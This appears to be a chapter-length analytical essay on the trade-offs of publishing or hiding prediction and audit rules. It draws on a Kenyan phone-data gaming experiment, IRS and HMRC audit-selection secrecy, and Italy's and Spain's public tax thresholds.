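Neither case shows how much accuracy a rule loses because people can see it. Measuring that requires applying the same rule to two groups and disclosing it to only one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) did this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*.

The researchers modelled the experiment on the lending apps that had become common in Kenya, which decide how much to lend based on how applicants use their phones. People were already gaming these apps. The researchers recount a case, reported by Bloomberg in 2015, of a man who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day.

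The researchers could not legally make loans, so they paid people according to what an app inferred about them. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Each week it gave the user a new "challenge". The important challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified the user as, for example, a high earner. Other targets included intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

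The experiment randomized how much information each person got. Some learned only the target and the maximum reward. Others also got the exact rule in plain words, such as a set number of shillings for every ten calls, and a calculator with sliders for trying out different amounts. The experiment also randomized whether the rule came from a standard model or from one designed with gaming in mind.

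### How to build gaming into a model

To build the second kind of model, the researchers had to measure how hard it is to change each kind of behaviour. They did this in the first 19 weeks by paying for one behaviour at a time. A participant might get 12 shillings for each incoming call one week, and a flat payment for doing nothing special in another. The researchers varied the behaviour and the price at random, so they could measure how much each behaviour changed for each extra shilling.

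They assumed that the difficulty of changing a habit grows with the square of the change. If a person would normally make x₀ calls a week and the rule pays β for each call, she chooses the number x that maximises βx − ½c(x − x₀)², where c measures how hard it is to change the number of calls. The best choice is x₀ + β/c, so the change doubles if the reward doubles and halves if c doubles. People in the experiment responded roughly this way, although they reacted less to penalties than to rewards.

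A standard model picks the weight β and a constant α to minimise the average of (y − α − βx₀)², where y is what the person ought to get. The manipulation-aware model minimises the average of (y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))² to account for how a larger weight changes behaviour.

The operator could subtract the change in behaviour if it were the same for everybody, but c differs from person to person. People near the top of the range found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people near the bottom, and the operator cannot tell them apart when it uses the rule. The model therefore relies less on behaviour that is easy to change. The results for the two rules for guessing income are as follows, in US cents.

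| Behaviour in a week | Cost of changing it (c) | Weight, standard rule | Weight, manipulation-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Each call made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |

People can easily change how many texts they send, so the second rule sharply reduces the weight on texts, while calls keep most of theirs. Under the standard rule, a participant who knows the formula is predicted to send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. Participants who saw the formula sent 17.5 fewer, with a standard error of 11, so the estimate is consistent with both the prediction and no change.

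Operators more often deal with gaming by dropping features that look easy to fake or by periodically retraining the model on new data. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that both approaches have drawbacks. Easily changed features may still contain useful information, and dropping all of them can leave a model with very little information. In one simulated example of retraining, people gamed the first feature, so the retrained model shifted weight to others. People then gamed those, and the model shifted weight back to the first. Each version looked accurate on the previous round's data. In a simulation with the Kenyan data, retraining did about as well as the manipulation-aware model after four rounds and then got worse.

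### What disclosure cost

For each rule, the researchers compared what they paid people with what those people should have received given their true income, intelligence and other traits. With the standard rules, the typical error (the root mean square) was $3.78 when they were secret and $4.64 when they were public, an increase of 23%. With public manipulation-aware rules, it was $4.13, 9.3% more than with the secret standard rules.

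That second figure shows how much accuracy an operator would lose by publishing its rule and switching to the better model at the same time. It makes the new model look slightly better than it should, because the manipulation-aware rules also had a slightly lower error when kept secret, at $3.71. Publishing them raised the error from that level by about 11%. For income alone, the difference between the two public rules was too small to distinguish from chance, but the new model's advantage is clear when all the targets are taken together.

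People who did not know the rule mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% among people who saw the rule. Secrecy therefore protected these rules, at least over one week and against people acting alone.

The 23% figure may be on the high side. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they preferred targets for which the two models gave clearly different rules, which tends to favour rules that are easy to game. They also limited each rule to three features so that it would fit on a small screen, and a person can keep three features in mind much more easily than the hundreds a lender uses.

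Another problem is that phone use did not predict some of these things well to begin with. A model with ten features explained only 2.6% of the variation in income. Paying everybody the same average amount would have given an error about 1.3% larger than that model's, so the income model had very little accuracy to lose. It is hard to say from this what would happen to a model that predicts well.

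### Small payments and short trials

The average payment under the public rules was under $4 a week, close to the typical Kenyan phone loan at the time, which the researchers put at $4.80. The result may therefore carry over to small loans, but a year of health insurance is worth far more. In the model, a reward ten times as large leads to a change ten times as large, but nobody tested that, and with more money at stake people would look for other methods. Somebody who buys a second phone, or writes a program to send the texts, can then change the numbers with almost no further effort or expense. The model's assumption that effort and expense grow with the square of the change does not hold for such a person.

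The trial was also short. The researchers tested the full rules over eight weeks, and each challenge lasted one week, which left little time for tricks to spread or for anyone to start selling them. They also recruited participants as individuals. Secrecy did not stop the man with 30 SIM cards, who had months to experiment, though he had neither the formula nor a calculator.

Some features of the experiment, though, may have encouraged more gaming than a real system would. Participants had a calculator that a real lender would be unlikely to provide, and the app openly invited them to act like a high earner. They risked nothing by trying. A benefit claimant who gives false answers may lose the benefit or face prosecution, and many people would not lie even if they were sure of getting away with it. The payments also rose gradually with the score, whereas a single threshold, as in Colombia,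 gives people just above it a strong reason to change a little and everyone else no reason to change.

An operator could try to estimate the damage inexpensively before publishing anything by asking people how they would react. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various kinds of phone use. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experiment's measures of how hard each behavior was to change. In simulations with the income rule, a model built on the guesses still achieved about 80% of the improvement that came from the full experiment, but it achieved none with the intelligence rule.

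Forecasts of the damage from publishing a rule deserve more caution. The researchers' model predicted that publication would raise the error of the manipulation-aware rules by 9.8%, which is very close to what happened. It also predicted that the error of the standard rules would more than double, from $3.66 to $7.78, but the error rose only to $4.64. The model greatly overstated this harm even though the researchers had spent months measuring how these same people respond to payments. Operators who refuse to publish a rule usually have much less evidence.

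## Tax authorities that keep audit selection secret: the United States and Britain

Neither the American nor the British tax authority has had to run anything like the Kenyan experiment to keep its audit rules secret. In the United States, Congress gave the rules special protection in the tax code. Britain relies on a general exemption in its freedom of information law, which two recent tribunal rulings tested. (Italy went the other way and published its audit threshold.)

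Tax authorities use audit rules to choose which returns to review, not to decide what anyone owes. An honest taxpayer who is selected should end up with the same tax bill, plus some worry and perhaps an accountant's fee. A cheat who knows the rules can report figures just inside the range that nobody checks.

### The DIF score and the law that protects it

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, gives individual tax returns a Discriminant Function (DIF) score. A discriminant function combines many features into one number to separate two groups, in this case returns that an auditor would probably correct and those an auditor would leave alone. A high score makes a return a candidate for audit. The public knows that the score exists and what it is for, but not which features, weights and cut-offs it uses.

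The IRS updates the formulas through its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of returns. The sample includes many returns that the existing formulas would have passed over, so the audits detect kinds of cheating that the formulas miss.

The DIF score is only one route to an audit, so someone who had the whole formula could still be audited for another reason. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), by the IRS's watchdog, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives figures for the division that audits individuals and small businesses. Its revenue agents, who do the more demanding audits, finished 102,343 audits of individual returns in the 2016 fiscal year. About 25% of these came from the DIF programme, down from 38% two years earlier, and about 17% came from the random sample. Most of the rest came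 from programmes aimed at particular problems, such as offshore accounts or dishonest tax preparers.

The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information* (2021), usually called section 6103, makes tax returns and the IRS's data about them confidential. Subsection (b)(2) exempts data that nobody can link to a particular taxpayer. That exemption alone would open anonymous audit records to freedom of information requests, but under the next sentence of the subsection, no law requires the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure "will seriously impair assessment, collection, or enforcement" of the tax laws.

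The clause allows secrecy without requiring it, so the IRS could publish its standards. The Secretary, whose department includes the IRS, decides whether disclosure *will* do *serious* harm. That wording looks demanding, but the clause does not specify what evidence the Secretary needs. The clause also covers the random audit data, which an outside statistician would need to check whether the score works. Congress added it in 1981, after two researchers, Susan and Philip Long, had sued the IRS for this kind of data.

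### Working back from the scores

The best-known argument for withholding the scores themselves comes from *Wilder v. Commissioner* (1985), a ruling by the federal district court for the Middle District of Alabama. Kenny Wilder requested documents from the IRS under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency blanked out his DIF score in two of them. The IRS argued that taxpayers who saw such scores might work out the scoring system, then file fraudulent returns that scored too low for an audit. The court agreed that disclosure "could well result in the circumvention of the law".

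The argument is sound if many scores are released, but weak for a single score. If the formula were linear with 40 features (an invented number), a cheat would need at least 41 scored returns to recover it, so one would be nearly useless. A tax preparer with a few hundred varied clients, all entitled to their scores, could probably recover the formula in one season. The court did not discuss how many scores a cheat would need, but it could hardly have given Wilder his score and refused the next few hundred people who asked.

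Knowing the formula would help a cheat more with some items on a tax return than with others. Employers report wages to the IRS separately, so a taxpayer would gain little from learning how wages affect the score. But a self-employed plumber's expenses may appear only on his own return, and if he knew the formula, he could adjust them until his score was low enough.

A later Supreme Court decision removed the ruling's legal basis but did not affect its reasoning about scores. The Alabama court had relied on an exemption for an agency's "internal personnel rules and practices", which judges at the time read broadly enough to cover law enforcement methods. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court limited the exemption to personnel matters. The IRS would now have to use section 6103 or a separate exemption for investigative techniques, which the Alabama court had declined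 to consider.

In an email the IRS (2019) released, one of its lawyers took the first of these routes. When a colleague asked about withholding information in a lawsuit, the lawyer replied that a DIF score counts as a selection standard and that the IRS would withhold it under section 6103. The lawyer quoted the clause but stopped before the condition about serious impairment, and did not mention any determination by the Secretary. The Secretary may have made one elsewhere, since the email only briefly answers a brief question, but someone reading it alone would conclude that the protection is automatic.

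### What people with inside access found

In 2019 the news site ProPublica mapped audit rates by county, using estimates that a former IRS economist had built from public statistics. The highest rates were in poor, mostly Black counties in the rural South. The map could not show whether Black taxpayers were audited more often than their neighbours, which would require individual records.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), a team of academics and Treasury staff, worked inside the government on *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. They had records of about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and about 780,000 audits, roughly one for every 190 returns. The IRS does not ask for taxpayers' race, so the researchers used first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

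They then calculated the gap in two ways. First, they averaged the audit rates, weighting each person by the estimated probability. This tends to understate the gap because it mixes some people into the wrong group. Second, they fitted a straight line relating the probability to the audit rate and compared the rates at its two ends, which tends to overstate the gap. These tendencies hold under conditions that the researchers checked against North Carolina voter records, in which people state their race. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

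Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. The IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants. It does most of these audits by post and selects them mainly with a system that checks claims against data on children and households, rather than with the DIF score. Publishing the DIF formula would therefore not have exposed the problem.

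The cause seems to be what the IRS was trying to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one claim has a 90% chance of containing a $1,000 error, while a claim from a small-business owner has a 40% chance of containing a $9,000 error. An agency that wants to avoid fruitless audits will pick the first, but one that wants to find the most unpaid tax will pick the second, where it can expect to find $3,600 rather than $900.

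Elzayn and colleagues used the results of random audits to simulate different rules for selecting which claimants of the credit to audit. Rules that selected the returns with the most unreported tax did not pick Black claimants at higher rates than others. A rule tended to pick Black claimants at higher rates if it minimised audits that found nothing, counted wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax, or limited the number of complicated returns, such as those with business income.

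The IRS could have disclosed the first two choices at little risk, since they concern the model's goal. Disclosing the limit on complicated returns would be riskier, because a business owner who knew about it would have less reason to fear an audit. Publishing audit rates by race would pose hardly any risk.

The IRS responded within months. In May 2023 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the Senate that the agency's own early work supported the finding. That September he announced a substantial cut in postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other credits, along with changes to the selection system to be tried in the next filing season. The IRS could make these changes without publishing its rules, but it had to let in researchers who could publish what they found.

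TIGTA used its access to compare the DIF scores of individual returns filed in 2015 with the outcomes of audits finished by the end of 2017. In most IRS classes of returns, the highest-scoring returns that revenue agents audited often did not lead to larger tax assessments than lower-scoring ones. TIGTA recommended that the IRS find out why. The IRS refused, saying that its random audits supported the formulas and that the results gave it nothing to act on.

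Either side could be right. TIGTA examined only returns that the IRS had chosen to audit, and an assessment reflects only what the auditor found. A score could also be good at predicting whether a return contains an error but poor at predicting how large the error is. Random audits are a fairer test because they include low-scoring returns, but section 6103 lets the IRS withhold the data from them. Publishing how much tax the random audits found in each broad range of scores would do much to settle the argument without revealing any weights.

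The IRS has extended its use of AI, announcing in September 2023 that AI had helped it choose 75 of the country's largest partnerships for audit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that the IRS had not finished documenting the AI models that help choose returns for the National Research Program. Inspectors depend on such documentation, so gaps in it weaken the usual defence of secrecy, which is that inspectors can check what the public cannot.

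### Language models and research tax credits in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives companies tax relief for research and development (R&D) as a lower tax bill or a cash payment, and the cash attracts criminals. HMRC has repeatedly used section 31(1)(d) of the Freedom of Information Act to refuse requests about how it checks claims. That section exempts information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice tax collection. Unlike the American clause, it requires HMRC to weigh the public interest in disclosure. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can look at the facts afresh.

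Tom Elsbury runs a business that specialises in R&D tax relief. In December 2023 he asked HMRC which language models, such as ChatGPT, its R&D compliance team used, for what purposes, with what results, under what policies and with what protection for claimants' data. Some of HMRC's letters had American spellings and em dashes, and made arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim, which led him to suspect that officials were using such models.

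HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, and repeated this in May. In September, while the ICO was investigating Elsbury's complaint, HMRC changed its answer and now wanted neither to confirm nor to deny that it held anything beyond what was already public.

The ICO accepted this in its *Decision notice* (2024). It reasoned that a "yes" might lead fraudsters to look for ways around the technology, while a "no" might encourage them to think there was none to get around. It therefore considered ambiguity "a powerful deterrent". It also accepted that an answer would be more likely than not to harm tax collection.

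That reasoning is too broad, because it would justify hiding the existence of almost any check. A stronger, narrower argument would have been that some claimants might write text designed to steer the summary if they knew that a language model summarised their project descriptions. HMRC may have argued something similar in its confidential submissions, but this would justify withholding only details of the model's task, and Elsbury's request also covered matters such as data protection.

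The First-tier Tribunal overturned the decision in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025). An authority that relies on this exemption must show a causal link between disclosure and a harm that is "real, actual or of substance", and how likely that harm is. The tribunal found that HMRC had made submissions but provided no evidence. It compared HMRC's change of position, after twice confirming that it held the information, to forcing a genie back into its bottle. It also held that the public interest favoured an answer, partly because HMRC's silence was adding to distrust that might discourage honest companies from claiming.

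Some of the tribunal's findings rest on weak evidence. The ICO did not attend the hearing, so nobody challenged Elsbury's account. The tribunal accepted that the spelling and punctuation in HMRC's letters indicated the use of AI, although these are poor clues. The tribunal also considered it plausible that distrust explained much of a recent fall in claims, from between 80,000 and 90,000 a year to 66,000, but HMRC's efforts against fraud could have caused the fall instead. The finding that HMRC had not proved any harm does not depend on either point, though the tribunal put much of its reasoning on harm in a confidential annex.

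The order required HMRC only to state whether it held the information in each part of the request, and then either supply it or issue a new refusal with reasons. This was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions*, HMRC had until 18 September 2025 to comply, and the ICO decided not to appeal.

*HMRC's plans for AI* (Cattell, 2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that HMRC denied that its team used generative AI to deal with claims. HMRC added that it had not approved the technology for writing letters to taxpayers. The newspaper also reported suggestions that individual caseworkers might have used it without permission, which HMRC's statement about approval does not rule out.

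Six months later, HMRC volunteered much more. According to its *Research and Development (R&D) Communication Forum Minutes* (2026), officials told companies and advisers in March that trained R&D caseworkers now had access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They also described a tool that summarises claim documents, which HMRC had tried only on finished cases. HMRC had earlier refused even to admit that it held this kind of information. Nobody has measured whether fraud rose as a result, but HMRC evidently no longer thought the risk justified secrecy.

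### When HMRC may still refuse

HMRC could still keep information about its fraud checks secret after the Elsbury ruling. ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026), decided on 9 July, concerned a request for information about R&D credit claims. HMRC withheld part of the information under section 31(1)(d) and said it did not hold the rest. The ICO upheld both answers and faulted HMRC only for breaking the rules on refusal notices. It had reached similar conclusions on R&D credits in two earlier decisions, both called *HM Revenue and Customs*, in January 2023 and April 2023.

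The two outcomes are compatible. The order in Elsbury's case required HMRC only to say whether it held the information, which it had already admitted, and left it free to try to withhold the contents. In the 2026 case HMRC acknowledged that it had relevant material and withheld the contents. The ICO sided with HMRC in both cases, but the First-tier Tribunal overturned its decision against Elsbury after examining the evidence. The law firm Linklaters points out that First-tier Tribunal rulings do not bind later cases.

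An earlier case, *George Greenwood v Information Commissioner* (2024), is a better guide to what HMRC can keep secret when a tribunal examines the withheld material. An investigative journalist had asked for HMRC's internal reports on lessons learned from running the R&D scheme. HMRC released a report on recent criminal attacks with parts blacked out, and gave the ICO a table explaining each deletion. The tribunal read the full report alongside the table.

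The tribunal let most of the deletions stand. It accepted that organised gangs continually probe HMRC's repayment systems, and that the deleted passages would help them judge where the system was weak and how likely an investigation was. It ordered HMRC to release some passages that posed no such risk. Those releases give some support to Greenwood's argument that public bodies have an interest in hiding their failures, although HMRC had not tried to hide that there had been a major fraud problem.

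Cattell reports that HMRC plans to use AI to pick cases for investigation, and that at a conference in 2025 it described "sophisticated risk modelling" that turns many parameters into a predictive score. If somebody asks for the features and weights of such a model, HMRC's position will be much closer to Greenwood's case than to Elsbury's, and it could probably withhold most of them. It would find it harder to explain how a fraudster could use the model's error rates, or a comparison of how often the model selects different groups of honest taxpayers.

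## Italy's published audit threshold

From 1998, Italy told each small firm how much revenue it had to declare to avoid one kind of tax audit. American and British authorities keep such figures secret. The scheme, called the Studi di Settore (Sector Studies), covered about 200 lines of business and applied to firms and self-employed people with revenue of up to about €5.2 million a year, a group that often hides income and is rarely audited.

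*Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori, 2024) describes how Italy's Sector Studies worked. The Revenue Agency and a publicly owned company, SOSE, used past returns to build a formula for each sector that predicted a firm's revenue from its costs, staff, equipment and premises. Each year, shortly before the tax season, the agency released free software called Gerico. A firm entered its figures and saw its "presumed revenue" before it filed. By law, the agency could base an assessment on the Sector Studies only if the firm declared less than its presumed revenue.

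Suppose the formula for upholsterers adds €0.90 for each euro spent on materials, €30,000 for each employee and €100 for each square metre of workshop. An upholsterer who spends €40,000 on materials, employs one person and rents 80 square metres has a presumed revenue of €74,000. If she plans to declare €70,000, Gerico shows her the gap while she can still change the figure.

She could also lower the threshold, because it depends on what she reports. Claiming a workshop of 60 square metres would cut the threshold by €2,000 without affecting her tax. Leaving out €4,000 of materials would cut it by €3,600 but add €4,000 to her taxable profit, which would leave her worse off. Santoro and Fiorio (2011), in *Taxpayer Behavior When Audit Rules Are Known*, note that the agency very rarely audited these inputs until at least 2006.

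The agency disclosed the formulas, most of the method behind them and what a firm gained by reaching its threshold, but firms had to guess how likely an audit was if they fell short. Firms on either side of the threshold could also be audited for reasons unrelated to the Sector Studies. *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance* (Di Gregorio and Paradisi, 2022), a presentation of earlier work on the same project, cites audit rates for individuals and partnerships from 2007 to 2010 of 10.5% for those below their threshold and 7.1% for those above it.

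### How much a firm hides

In Di Gregorio and colleagues' model, a firm chooses an amount of revenue e to hide, which saves it tax at rate τ. With probability p, an audit finds all the hidden revenue, and the firm pays γ times the tax it evaded. Hiding revenue also has a cost c(e), which could be the work of keeping false accounts, and each further euro is harder to hide. The firm picks the e that maximises τe(1 − pγ) − c(e).

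Suppose the tax rate is 0.3, the penalty factor γ is 2, and hiding an amount e of revenue costs a firm e²/200. The audit probability p is 0.2 for firms that declare less than 100 and 0.05 for the rest. A firm hides revenue until hiding the next unit costs as much as it saves, which happens when e/100 = 0.3(1 − 2p). It therefore hides 18 when p is 0.2 and 27 when p is 0.05.

A firm that earned 110 can hide 18 and declare 92, or hide only 10 and declare exactly 100 to get the lower audit risk. The first option is worth 18 × 0.18 − 18²/200 = 1.62 and the second 10 × 0.27 − 10²/200 = 2.20, so the firm declares 100. A firm that earned 105 could hide only 5 at the threshold, which is worth about 1.2, so it hides 18 instead and declares 87, accepting the higher audit risk. The two options are equally good for a firm that earned about 107. Firms that earned between about 107 and 127 declare exactly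 100, and those that earned more can hide the full 27 and still clear the threshold.

| True revenue | Declared if every firm faces the 0.2 risk | Declared with the public threshold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 110 | 92 | 100 | +8 |
| 120 | 102 | 100 | −2 |
| 130 | 112 | 103 | −9 |

Disclosure raises some declarations and lowers others, and the firms that declare exactly 100 include both kinds. All of them are gaming the rule, since each hides at least 7 and still escapes closer scrutiny. But the firm that earned 110 also pays tax on 8 more than it would have without disclosure. Some of the bunching here therefore reflects extra tax, unlike the bunching at Colombia's poverty threshold, which was a sign of money going to the wrong people.

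The table's comparison slightly disfavors the threshold rule, because auditing every firm at the higher rate takes more audits. Suppose true revenues are spread evenly from 50 to 150. Under the threshold rule, the agency then audits about 13.5% of firms, and the average firm hides 19.9. If the agency chose the same number of firms at random, each firm would hide 21.9.

With this cost function, firms hide less in total under the threshold than under random audits, whatever the spread of revenues, provided that some firms crowd at the threshold and none is so small that it hides everything. Halving the tax saved from hiding a euro halves the amount a firm hides, so moving audits from one group to another does not change the total hidden. The whole advantage comes from firms at the threshold, which hide less than their low audit risk would otherwise lead them to. With other cost functions, the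 total hidden could be higher or lower under the threshold than under random audits.

The scheme also depends on the agency keeping its word. When thousands of firms declare exactly their presumed revenue, the agency has good reason to suspect them. If firms expected it to act on that suspicion, they would gain nothing by raising their declared revenue to the threshold. The law prevented the agency from acting on such suspicion, at least for audits based on the Sector Studies.

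The model leaves out the harm to honest firms because it assumes that audits don't burden them. If the upholsterer really earned €70,000 in a bad year, she might still declare €74,000 to avoid the trouble of an audit. Di Gregorio and Paradisi doubt that this explains much of the bunching, because bunching is more common where tax evasion is more common. That is reasonable as a claim about the average firm, but it doesn't rule out harm to individual honest firms like hers.

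### The crowd at the threshold

Di Gregorio and colleagues obtained more than 26 million confidential Sector Study files covering 2007 to 2016, including every file for the first four years. They used the smooth part of the distribution to estimate how many firms would have declared between 0% and 1% above their presumed revenue if nothing changed at that level. The number of firms above that estimate was about 9.6 times the estimate itself.

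Firms probably did not reach the threshold by selling more, because Gerico came out after the end of the year it applied to. The agency kept each formula for up to three years, so firms could in principle have learned to aim for it, but bunching did not increase the longer a formula was in use.

Bunching was stronger in provinces with more evasion by other measures, such as unpaid television licences, buildings missing from the land register and anonymous reports to a website about traders who gave no receipt. A province one standard deviation higher on an index of the official measures had about half a standard deviation more bunching. Bunching was much stronger in sectors that sell to consumers than in those that sell to other businesses, whose records make revenue harder to hide. Provinces and sectors differ in many other ways, but together with the timing, these patterns are good evidence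 that most firms at the threshold were adjusting their declarations rather than their sales.

Santoro and Fiorio had found the same crowd in a sample of about 23,000 manufacturing firms for 2005. Firms with fewer employees, firms in the south and firms that kept full accounts declared less relative to their threshold. Until 2006, firms with full accounts had some legal protection because a shortfall in a single year was not enough to justify an audit. They declared about 3% less in the main estimates, which fits the idea that firms hide more when they know they are safer, but the difference disappeared when the researchers included firms slightly above the threshold.

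The average fine and the past audit rate in a firm's industry had no clear effect. Santoro and Fiorio stress that their results are descriptive, because they could not compare firms with and without the scheme.

Their paper also raises the possibility that the scheme worked partly because firms overestimated the risk of an audit. The agency audited only about 4% of the firms that fell short, but there is anecdotal evidence that tax advisers told clients an audit was automatic. If so, publishing the threshold while leaving the chance of an audit vague may have raised more tax than publishing both. That would be a reason to decide separately whether to publish a threshold and whether to publish the chance of a check.

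### Does disclosure beat secrecy?

The reward regime, a reform that began in 2011, increased the benefit of reaching the threshold. Firms that also kept certain accounting ratios within set ranges gained more protection from other kinds of audit, and the agency had one year less to audit them. The government encouraged the agency to pursue firms that fell short. The reform covered 54 sectors in 2011 and 155 by 2015, which let Di Gregorio and colleagues compare sectors already covered with those not yet covered.

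Firms moved towards their thresholds from both sides, as the model predicts, so some that had been declaring more than their presumed revenue began to declare less. Even so, reported gross profits in the reformed sectors were on average 16.2% higher over the following six years than the comparison implied they would have been without the reform. Reported revenue was about 12% higher on average, and this gap grew from 2.4% in the first year to 20.4% in the sixth. Firms also reported higher costs, which offset some of the extra revenue for tax purposes.

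The reform widened the difference in audit risk between the two sides of a threshold that was public both before and after, so the comparison with secrecy has to come from the model. A flat rule can be treated as a threshold with no such difference. Introducing even a small difference draws many firms to the threshold, but each further increase draws fewer, while firms safely above it go on hiding more. Under certain conditions, total declarations therefore rise steeply at first and then level off or fall. If they were still rising when the reform widened the difference, they must also have been higher with the pre-2011 difference than they would have been with none. Di Gregorio and colleagues conclude that the original public threshold did better than a flat, secret rule that used more audits.

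Two conditions must hold, and neither is demanding. First, the agency must audit few of these firms to begin with, which is true of small businesses in Italy. Second, the number of firms must not fall too steeply just above the range where firms start moving to the threshold. If true revenues follow a bell curve centred on the prediction, the second condition holds if firms hide less than one standard deviation of revenue.

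The third condition, that the reform lowered audit risk above the threshold by enough relative to any increase below it, is harder to check. If 70% of firms earn less than the threshold plus the amount they would hide under a flat rule, the condition holds only if the risk below the threshold rose by at most 0.43 percentage points for each point it fell above. Di Gregorio and Paradisi find this plausible because the reform was mainly meant to protect firms that complied, but they did not measure either change. If the reform worked mostly by frightening firms below the threshold, it would show that the threat of more audits raises tax, which is much less surprising. They found that the profit gains were concentrated among firms that had been below the threshold, but this would be expected whether firms responded to lower risk above it or higher risk below it.

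The study supports publishing a threshold over auditing at random, but it provides less evidence about a well-designed secret score. Its model assumes that a firm under a secret rule expects the same audit risk whatever it declares. In practice, taxpayers can guess that a very low figure looks suspicious, and an agency can use its predictions in secret to choose better targets. The model also leaves out the money that audits bring in, so it doesn't count the benefit of finding more evasion under a secret rule. That omission is minor for small Italian firms but could be serious for large companies, where a single audit may recover a lot of tax.

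The largest effects, in the fifth and sixth years, are also the least certain. The main comparison used only the 155 sectors that joined by 2016, and all of them had joined by 2015, so the last two years had no unreformed sectors to compare against. A method designed for reforms that arrive in stages gave a similar pattern but could estimate only the first four years. The comparison also covers only firms that filed every year from 2007 to 2016. These firms were larger than the others and more likely to have met the conditions for the rewards before the reform.

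In earlier work, Di Gregorio and Paradisi reached a similar conclusion by another method. They used the bunching and differences in local tax rates to estimate how firms respond to audit risk, then simulated what firms would have declared if all had faced the same risk. Disclosure raised declared revenue by 7.7% compared with auditing everyone at the lower rate, and by 6.3% compared with the higher rate. These figures depend heavily on the assumed costs of hiding revenue, but they come from before the reform, so they avoid the problem of separating the effects of protection and threats.

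### Spain's threshold points the other way

Spain also has a public threshold, but it gives firms a reason to declare less. Since 1995 a special unit of the tax authority has monitored firms that report more than about €6 million of revenue a year. Tax rates and reporting duties are the same on both sides of the threshold, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified on average. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) studied company accounts from 1995 to 2007 and found a clear excess of firms just below €6 million.

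Firms close enough to the threshold to respond reduced their reported revenue by an estimated €94,000 on average, or 1.6%. Many of these firms did not react, and the ones that reacted cut their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

A Spanish firm with €6.2 million of revenue can face less scrutiny by hiding €250,000 and reporting less than €6 million. In Italy, hiding more revenue moved a firm toward or below its threshold, where the audit risk was higher. Italy could put the higher risk below the threshold because each firm's threshold was based on a prediction for that firm. If a single €6 million threshold had applied to every firm, extra scrutiny below it would have fallen on every honest small business.

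Bunching in Spain was strongest among firms that sell to other businesses, the opposite of the Italian pattern. Those firms had the most to gain by avoiding closer monitoring, because it is most effective where transactions leave a paper trail. In Italy, the firms that bunched were those that could most easily change their figures.

This does not mean that Spain would do better without the unit. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that firms above the threshold reported taxable profits of about 6% of revenue, compared with 5% for firms below it, and calculated that extending the closer monitoring to smaller firms would bring substantial net benefits. Lowering the threshold would also move the bunching down, but the firms near the new threshold would have less revenue to hide.

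### The scores that replaced the Sector Studies

Italy replaced the Sector Studies from the 2018 tax year with "synthetic indices of fiscal reliability", or ISA. Each business gets a score from 1 to 10. A score of 8 or higher brings benefits, which increase with the score. The government still publishes many details of the calculation. For one line of business, Gazzetta Ufficiale (2019), the official gazette, lists indicators that include revenue, value added and income per worker, and how long the firm holds its stock.

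Under the Revenue Agency's rules for the 2025 tax year, a firm can still reach the score needed for the benefits by voluntarily declaring extra income (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2026). A firm with a score of 7.6 therefore has a reason to declare a little more, but once it reaches 8 it has less reason to continue, much as under the old threshold.

*Gli Indici Sintetici di Affidabilità Fiscale*, a report by the finance ministry's research office (Direzione Studi e Ricerche Economico-Fiscali), covers about 2.69 million taxpayers for 2024, of whom 46.7% scored at least 8. Their average income was €91,082, compared with €56,100 for everyone with a score. Firms that declare a higher income per worker tend to score better in the first place, so this gap does not show that the rewards led anyone to declare more. Average income also rose by 8.6% in a year when the economy grew by 2.8% before adjusting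 for inflation, but the scores had already been in place for six years, so they are not an obvious cause of the jump. The report does not give the number of firms that scored exactly 8, which would be the simplest sign of bunching.

Firms could still report false data. The agency writes to small firms whose ISA data contain anomalies, under rules it set out in July 2025 (Agenzia delle Entrate, 2025). It publishes some of the triggers for these letters, including a difference of more than €2,000 between the ISA data and the tax return. That trigger is fairly safe to publish, since a firm can avoid it only by making the two sets of figures agree.

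In the trade press, Fabio Sartori warns in *Da affidabilità a presunzione* that basing tax assessments on low scores could turn a tool for choosing whom to check into an automatic presumption of evasion. An honest firm with a poor year would then have to prove its innocence to the agency or declare income it never earned.

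## Welfare fraud models in Europe: what secrecy hid and what disclosure showed

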